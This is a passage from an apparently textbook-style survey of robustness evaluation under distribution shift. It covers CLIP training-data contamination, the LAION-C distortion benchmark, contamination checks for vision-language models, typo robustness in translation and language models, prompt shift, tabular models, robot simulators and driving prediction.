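They removed every LAION picture that was closer to some test picture than anything in ImageNet was, that is, every $x$ with $s(t_i,x)>s_i(\text{ImageNet})$ for some $i$. They also added the ImageNet training images, so that each test picture had the same closest match as it would for a model trained on ImageNet. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch. The table shows accuracy in percent.

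| Training data | Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without lookalikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Without lookalikes of six ImageNet tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

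Removing the sketch lookalikes, about 4% of the data, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. The CLIP model still scored some 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of a network trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. LAION contained exact or near-exact copies of 3.1% of the sketches, and accuracy on those sketches was at most 69%, so by the formula above the copies contributed less than one point.

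However, this method leaves most sketches in the training data. It removes a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test picture, but keeps less similar sketches of dogs and sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognize a sketch of a dog.

### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They found that after the collection was pruned for six tests, at least 6.4% of its pictures, or more than 11 million, were still renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They distinguish sample contamination, in which the training data contains test pictures or close matches, from domain contamination, in which it contains other pictures of the same kind.

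To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, since natural pictures preserve fine detail while renditions have flat or simplified surfaces. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the threshold so that 98% of the validation pictures assigned to a category belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. In several of these, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the pictures belonged to the opposite category.

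They then trained the same type of CLIP model from scratch on different collections of 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned tests of natural pictures and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Natural pictures (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

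The model trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. But LAION-Natural also lacks the random sample's many ambiguous pictures, so the last row is a cleaner comparison. There, replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on natural pictures.

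The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so the researchers expect a similar loss for larger ones. Even 17.8% may be slightly too high, since a classifier with 98% precision could have left around a million unsuitable pictures in LAION-Natural.

These results fit the pruning study. Training on close lookalikes of the test sketches contributed little, while training on renditions in general contributed a lot. The results also agree with the adjustment by Shi and colleagues, which used web pictures as a second ordinary test and removed most of the advantage of web-trained models.

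Renditions don't explain all of CLIP's robustness, though. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had about as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on varied photographs may help a model classify new kinds of photographs, or LAION may already contain plenty of odd angles and cluttered rooms. Testing this by removing a domain from the training data would be hard because it is unclear what would define the domain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out for ImageNet-A.

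CLIP's developers themselves found a kind of picture that was new to their model, the handwritten digits in MNIST. A search found almost nothing like them in CLIP's training data. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, and a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels did better. The developers describe CLIP's approach as hoping that varied enough training data will make all data "effectively in-distribution". This can work well in practice, and a developer whose model has to handle drawings should put drawings in the training data. But a high score on drawings then doesn't show that the model can handle styles it has never seen, because it was trained on drawings.

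### LAION-C: distortions meant to be new

Artificial tests have the same problem. The web is full of noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a model's web training data already includes much of the corruption found in ImageNet-C. *LAION-C* replaces these corruptions with six that are rare even on the web. Its developers checked that the distorted pictures were still recognizable by fine-tuning a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The model had been pretrained on two billion LAION pictures. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

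| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar color replace its tiles | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | Strips and color channels shift sideways, with lines on top | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace it | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it | 64.4 | 89.8 |
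| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares in a grid become alternately lighter and darker | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The test uses ImageNet validation images from 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, because people can't choose quickly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Each broad category has 273 images, and each image appears with each of the six distortions at five strengths, which gives 131,040 test pictures. The developers removed images that showed objects from more than one broad category. They set the highest strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

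They checked in three ways that the distortions were newer than ImageNet-C's. They searched LAION for the ImageNet-C corruptions by name and easily found similar pictures. They compared difficulty, and found that strong models scored almost equally well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. Finally, they measured the Fréchet distance between each test and LAION. This describes each collection by the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features that a CLIP model computes for its pictures:

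$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance is zero when the two means and the two covariances match. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

None of these checks proves that a distortion is absent from the training data. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established art forms with plenty of examples online. Difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, because an almost black picture is very hard to recognize without being new. The Fréchet distance between two collections also reflects differences other than distortion, such as which objects they show. Together, the checks are good evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION, but weaker evidence about models trained on other data.

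### People against models on LAION-C

The developers tested 58 vision models and 19 students, who gave 11,400 responses in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. The two were about equally accurate on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far more accurate than models on distorted pictures.

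This compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people working under time pressure. Someone with half a minute to study a mosaic might do better. The comparison still shows that the best models can handle distortions they have probably rarely seen, so their robustness doesn't come only from training on the distortions in the test.

The models also made different mistakes from people. The developers measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often this would happen by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

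$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right on 80% of pictures would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. If they agree in this way on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.375. Between people and models, $\kappa$ ranged from 0 to 0.4. A person reviewing a model's work therefore can't assume that the model will fail on the pictures that look difficult.

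### The price of novelty

Images with common kinds of damage are also common on the web, so a corruption has to be strange to be new to a web-trained model. LAION-C acknowledges this and treats its test as a stand-in for unforeseen problems. Some of its distortions roughly match real conditions, as stickers resemble objects that block the view and the checkerboard resembles hard shadows. Another turns a scene into bent vertical lines, which no camera does. Since even ordinary corruptions often predict natural robustness poorly, a good LAION-C score is weak evidence that a model will work with a new camera or in a new hospital.

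The choice of test depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with unfamiliar input needs a test like LAION-C. A company whose users send blurry photographs should test on blur, even if the model saw millions of blurry pictures in training, because the company needs accuracy regardless of how the model achieves it.

LAION-C will also lose its novelty if developers train on it or if its pictures spread across the web. This could raise scores substantially. In the fine-tuning experiment, accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while accuracy on undistorted images barely changed.

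### Scores on the older tests in 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* reported in 2025 that average accuracy on the 16-category ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even for stronger corruptions. Models still had much room to improve, but the test no longer separated the leading ones well. Among nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 10 points on the older robustness tests and 27 on LAION-C. In a 2026 comparison, one vision transformer reached 70.7% on the full ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 categories.

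Wrong labels limit how high a model can score on the natural tests. Given the label errors that Volkov and colleagues estimated for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, a model that recognized every object would score roughly 95%. Differences between models near that level could reflect which labelling errors they share.

In the 2026 results from Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that handles both text and images, was about 19 points behind the specialized classifier EVA-02 on ImageNet's original labels. But three general-purpose models of this kind lost far less accuracy than the classifier EfficientNetV2 on ImageNet's toys, drawings and other imitations. Exposure to many drawings in training could explain this, but the models' training data are secret.

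The LAION-C paper also tested two such models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found the distortions challenging for both. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

### Checking for contamination when the training data are secret

*Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check that needs only a model's answers. An image generator changes a picture so that a different answer becomes correct, for example by changing the speed limit on a road sign from 35 to 45. A model that has memorized the original question will tend to answer 35.

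To test the method, they trained two open models on the questions in MMStar, a multiple-choice test about pictures. The table shows accuracy on the original and changed questions for one of their training methods.

| Model | Passes through the test questions | Original (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | One | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Three | 54.3 | 38.2 |
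| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three | 96.0 | 63.6 |

Every contaminated model did worse on the changed questions, and both clean models did better. Some older checks missed contamination in the same models. One of them, which rearranges the answer options, failed to flag LLaVA after two or three passes.

However, the changed questions were much easier, since the clean models gained 16 and 31 points on them. A model that had memorized only part of the test might also gain a few points and be judged clean. Park and colleagues contaminated the models only in fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a test that appeared once in a huge pretraining collection.

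More checks are possible when testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to answers. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tried four methods on questions about medical images. They included BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on such questions, for comparison. Two of the methods, which look for suspiciously easy questions, flagged BLIP-2 as well as the medical models. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against using either method without an outside model for comparison.

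Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in random orders, as it might if it had been trained on the file. On one dataset, this method flagged LLaVA-OneVision, but it also flagged BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions by source. On OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five suspected models but not BLIP-2, which is much better evidence that those five were trained on the file.

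The fourth method searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles for close matches. It flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE dataset with one image encoder and 4.2% with another. When the researchers inspected all 20 flagged images, they found at most one possible copy. The other matches showed the same view of different patients.

Someone who has to judge a robustness claim about a closed model could proceed as follows:

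1. Decide what has to be new. If the claim is that the model has not memorized the test, only copies matter. If the claim is that it can handle an unfamiliar style or type of damage, any similar training pictures matter.
2. Compare dates. A model cannot have trained on photographs that people took after its data collection ended. CLIP's developers ruled out copies of ObjectNet this way. Dates don't rule out similar pictures.
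3. Search a public web collection, such as LAION, as a substitute for the secret data. Look for the style or corruption as well as for copies, and inspect the closest matches by eye. Many matches make exposure likely, but finding none is weaker evidence, because the developer may have used other sources.
4. Change some of the pictures so that the correct answers change, and compare scores. Include a model that cannot have seen the test, to show how much easier or harder the changed version is.
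5. If the model gives probabilities, test whether it favors the published order, again with a comparison model.
6. Collect a small set of new pictures and keep it private. *MMBench-Live* (2026) takes a related approach and continually renews a public test of models that handle images and text. New pictures can be harder than the old ones, as ImageNetV2's were, so older models should take both versions too.
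7. Make the claim match the evidence. If nobody can show that sketches were new to the model, the result supports "accurate on sketches" but not "robust to unfamiliar styles".

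## Applying the two kinds of test to text, tables and robots

Outside image recognition, test builders need more precautions to keep the right answer fixed when they alter inputs, and in some fields they hardly alter inputs at all. Blurring a photograph of a dog rarely changes what it shows, but changing one letter can turn "now" into "not", and changing one number can turn a safe borrower into a risky one. Moving an object out of a robot's reach can make its task impossible.

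### Typing errors made by programs and by people

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two kinds of shift on systems that translate French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks into English. For the artificial errors, a program swapped or shuffled the letters of each word, or replaced one letter with the letter on a neighboring key. For the natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing, and substituted them for the correct words wherever they had a match.

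The table shows French results for a model that builds its representation of each word from its letters. The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Shuffled letters | Neighboring keys | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Shuffled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighboring keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
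| Both programmed errors | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on a programmed error almost eliminated the harm from that error, but barely helped with errors made by people. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the human errors in German to find out why. About a third came from how a word sounds, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third were missing letters, and their programs produced neither kind.

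The columns don't show which errors are worse, because the programs altered nearly every word, while only about 41% of the French test words had a known misspelling. The 36.0 is probably also too high, because the model had likely seen many of the test's exact misspellings in training. The training and test errors came from the same French table, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average.

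This "natural" test is a hybrid, because a program inserted genuine errors into clean text. It would count as artificial under Taori and colleagues' criterion. The advantage is that each sentence still has its clean version and its correct translation.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got better results by adding random deletions and insertions to the programmed errors. On German text with human errors in 39% of the words, their model's BLEU score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss from its score of 34.2 on clean text. Without deletions in training, it reached only 15.0. That fits the many missing letters in the German sample, and shows that training on artificial errors can help a model handle natural errors that resemble them.

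But the benefit was tiny at realistic error rates. With errors in 2.4% of the German words, the gain was 0.2 points, and real Reddit posts showed no clear gain. Only about 2% of the English words in that Reddit collection are misspelled. The posts differ from ordinary text mainly in slang, new names, grammar and emoticons, which random letter changes don't imitate.

### What changed with larger language models

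Later models are much more robust to both kinds of error. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested small models that each handle one language pair (OPUS), a translation model for 202 languages (NLLB), a language model adapted to translation (Tower) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words and fitted a line to the drop in COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The slope is the number of points a model would lose if every word had an error.

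The natural errors came from social media posts that people had corrected by hand, so each noisy post has a clean counterpart. The posts have no reference translations, so another model estimated the quality of each translation. The table shows the points lost in both tests when translating between English (EN) and German (DE).

| Model | Swapped letters, EN to DE | Real posts, EN to DE | Swapped letters, DE to EN | Real posts, DE to EN |
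|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 73.6 | 6.5 | 65.8 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 22.5 | 2.7 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 19.4 | 1.7 | 28.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

This comparison tests artificial and natural shifts directly. The same models rank best and worst under both, but NLLB and Tower rank differently when translating from German. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the most robust one also translated clean text better than OPUS, so general ability could explain much of the agreement. The slopes also describe an extreme level of noise. If 2% of the words had swapped letters, even OPUS would lose only about 1.5 points.

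Current tests still use high error rates. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) alters 5% to 30% of the words in a prompt, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes up to 70%. Zhao and colleagues made the individual errors more realistic, though. Their program uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors in longer words and swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these errors natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 with cruder errors. The 18 language models tested also performed better with the realistic errors, possibly because their training text contained similar ones. A test that uses crude errors may therefore exaggerate how much typos harm users.

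*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that when people talk to a product, an AI transcription model may rewrite what they said before the language model receives it. Typing errors, even realistic ones, are therefore the wrong test for such a product.

### Keeping the right answer the same in text

Typing errors can change a question's meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore add no errors to numbers, whether written as digits or words, or to the task instructions. They accept that this makes the test slightly less realistic. In programming tasks, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adds errors only to the written description of what the program should do, not to the surrounding code.

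Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded student answers that a program had altered, and synonyms reduced its reliability more than any other change. But in cases the paper examined, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. The model may be right to mark such an answer wrong, so part of the measured loss in reliability could come from the test. People should check a sample of the altered texts before using them to score a model.

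### Shifts in what users ask

A language model in use also receives prompts that contain no errors but differ from those it trained on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests this with LENS, which is built from WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts to OpenAI's models. Unlike the examples in the WILDS review and code datasets, these prompts have no single correct answer to use as a label.

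Seegmiller and Preum split the English prompts in three ways. The time splits use earlier prompts for training and prompts from a later period for testing. The user splits form eight groups by how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day, using internet addresses as a proxy for individual users. The location splits use nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo. The splits give 192 pairs of training and test data, built from 27 training sets. Fine-tuning three base models on each training set produced 81 models.

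For comparison, they trained "oracle" models on data from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts per split, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Because the prompts were the same, harder prompts alone can't explain a loss to the oracle. This resembles the test-to-test comparison that Koh and colleagues found too expensive for WILDS.

They also measured the size of each shift, which is only assumed in most tests. Their most sensitive measure was MAUVE, which converts texts to numerical representations and compares the distributions of two collections. The score is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

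| Split | Number of splits | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost. A model could lose nearly every comparison by giving slightly worse answers, so the figure doesn't measure a drop in accuracy. For shifts over time, the oracle won only about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. Both the measured shift and the loss rate grew with the delay between training and test data.

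User groups differed slightly less than time periods by MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice as high, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of split. The design is probably part of the reason. In the time splits, the oracle trains on all prompts up to the test period, including the period that supplied the other model's data, so the two models have much in common. In the other splits, their training data come from different groups or places.

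The oracles may also have had an unfair advantage. Their training and test prompts were separate but sampled from the same group or place, so many of the same people probably wrote both. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reuse a template. An oracle could therefore have trained on several near-copies of a test prompt, just as a wildlife model could learn which animals appear at each camera. This overlap is realistic for a service whose users return, but it exaggerates the difficulty of serving new ones. Putting all of a person's prompts into either training or testing would show how much of the 87% and 88% remains.

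LENS has no artificial tests, so it can't show whether a model that copes with typing errors also copes with new users.

### Tables

Few changes to a table are certain to preserve the label. If a program adds noise to a borrower's income, for example, nobody can confirm from the altered row that the borrower would still have repaid the loan. It is safer to divide real records by region, income or another recorded factor, and keep the outcomes that actually occurred.

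Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models with splits of this kind. A tabular foundation model first learns from many tables. It then receives labelled rows from a new table as context and predicts the labels of other rows without further training.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What differs in the shifted test | Ordinary test rows | Shifted test rows |
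|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a home equity credit line | Share of borrowers who repay | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has a high level of lead in the blood | Household poverty | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | Whether a person votes | Region (the South) | 4,694 | 23,103 |

The drops in AUC ranged from 0.003 for Voting to 0.060 for Childhood Lead. Models with a higher ordinary score also tended to score higher under the shift, as in many image tests.

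The HELOC result is hard to interpret. With 278 ordinary test rows and an AUC of about 0.72, the margin of error is at least 0.06 in either direction, as large as the biggest drop in the study. AUC is also a poor score for label shift because it measures only how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. If only the share of borrowers who repay had changed, the expected AUC would be the same in both tests. The predicted probabilities would be less accurate, as in the outbreak example, so a test of label shift should include calibration.

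Loza and colleagues also asked whether models that learned from real tables are more robust than those that learned from synthetic ones. The group they label "real" had a slightly higher median AUC under shift, about 0.78 against 0.77 for the synthetic group, but its average drop was larger, at 0.019 against 0.012. They conclude that learning from real tables doesn't make a model more robust.

The grouping is too unreliable to support a conclusion either way. The "real" group includes TabFM, which the same paper describes as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra, which mixes two ways of generating artificial tables. Mitra also accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than Childhood Lead and Voting provide, so its weaker results may be partly due to having less data. A fair comparison would require training the same model once on real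 tables and once on artificial ones.

### Why tests for robots use simulators

A robot's actions change what its camera sees next, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect the next picture. If a robot knocks over a can, later camera images show the can lying down. Adding blur to recorded images therefore can't show whether the robot would recover. In a simulator, a program can introduce the same disturbance at the same stage of a task for every robot and check whether the task succeeded.

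*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this for simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It has 22 static shifts, which the program sets before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin while the robot is working. A static shift might place the basket somewhere unusual, which tests whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar scene. A runtime shift might move the basket after the robot has picked up the can, to test whether the robot detects the change and adjusts.

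The goal and the automatic check for success stay the same. Objects must remain reachable, and a collision-free path must exist. The researchers reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds, running each task twice per round with an existing robot policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions). They corrected or removed tasks that no longer worked.

They tested 17 policies on eight tasks set aside for evaluation. The table shows success rates for six of the policies, in percent.

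| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

Across all 17, success fell by an average of about 32 points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime shifts. The two sets contain different disturbances, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that runtime shifts are easier. The static set, for example, includes a change to the timing of control signals under which most policies almost never succeeded.

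Comparing static and runtime versions of the same shift is more informative. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the destination was in an unusual place from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the run. With changes in camera position, it succeeded in only 6.3% of runs under the static shift but 60.8% under the runtime one, possibly because the robot had already done some of the work with a normal view before the camera moved. Because results can differ this much in either direction, a developer can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

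Rewording the instruction had little effect. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded in 94.6% of runs. This may not reflect language understanding, because high-performing policies also made nearly the same movements when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction will pass any rewording test, so such a test needs a counterpart in which a new instruction requires the robot to do something different.

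Some low scores on combined shifts may reflect broken tasks. All five policies tested succeeded in at least 69% of runs when either the opening or the object color changed alone, but in only 9% to 13% when both changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as evidence that robustness to single shifts doesn't carry over to combinations. However, the combination might have made seven of the eight tasks impossible, in which case a policy that always completed the remaining one would score 12.5%. The six rounds of review covered the individual shifts, and builders should check combinations just as carefully.

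Training on the disturbances helped much more with some than with others. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, with five types of disturbance. On the evaluation tasks, average success under those five types rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a displaced camera. The policy had trained on these types of disturbance, though not on the evaluation tasks, so this resembles training a classifier on ImageNet-C's own corruptions.

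All of these shifts are artificial, including the runtime ones. The study has no matching tests on physical robots, so it can't show whether the policies would rank the same way in a real kitchen.

### Driving data without a simulator

Models that only predict traffic can be tested without a simulator, because a prediction can't change what the recorded cars did next. *ControlledShifts*, which re-splits recorded traffic by a chosen property, uses about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's self-driving data. The label is the path a road user actually took.

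One of its three splits holds out the 15% of scenes with the most safety-relevant interactions for the self-driving car. Another holds out unusual road layouts. The third holds out the most crowded 15% of scenes and removes the road users who, according to human annotators, didn't influence the car. Removing them shouldn't change the prediction for the car. The average error in the final position rose by 21% on this split, but either the removal or the unfamiliar scenes could have caused the increase. Testing the same scenes with nobody removed would separate the two effects, and would compare an artificial with a natural shift on the same data.

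To combine results, *ControlledShifts* divides a reference model's error by the tested model's error, on both seen and unseen scenes:

$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}.$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of error measures. For the "quality" score, the reference is a simple model that uses only the car's own past movement. For "stability", the reference is a model of the same type as the one being tested, but trained and tested on a random split. The two scores ranked the models in almost opposite order. A model called Wayformer had the best quality score, while the simple model lost the least accuracy under the shifts, partly because it was less accurate to begin with.

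The stability score can also hide a decline in performance. On the safety split, Wayformer's final-position error was 2.11 meters on seen scenes and 2.36 on unseen ones, compared with 2.31 and 2.33 under the random split. Dividing the random-split errors by the safety-split errors gives 1.09 and 0.99, which combine to 1.04. The model appears to have improved under the shift because moving the most dangerous scenes out of the seen set made that set easier. Wayformer's collision rate, which matters more for use in a car, was 27% higher on the unseen scenes than on the seen ones.
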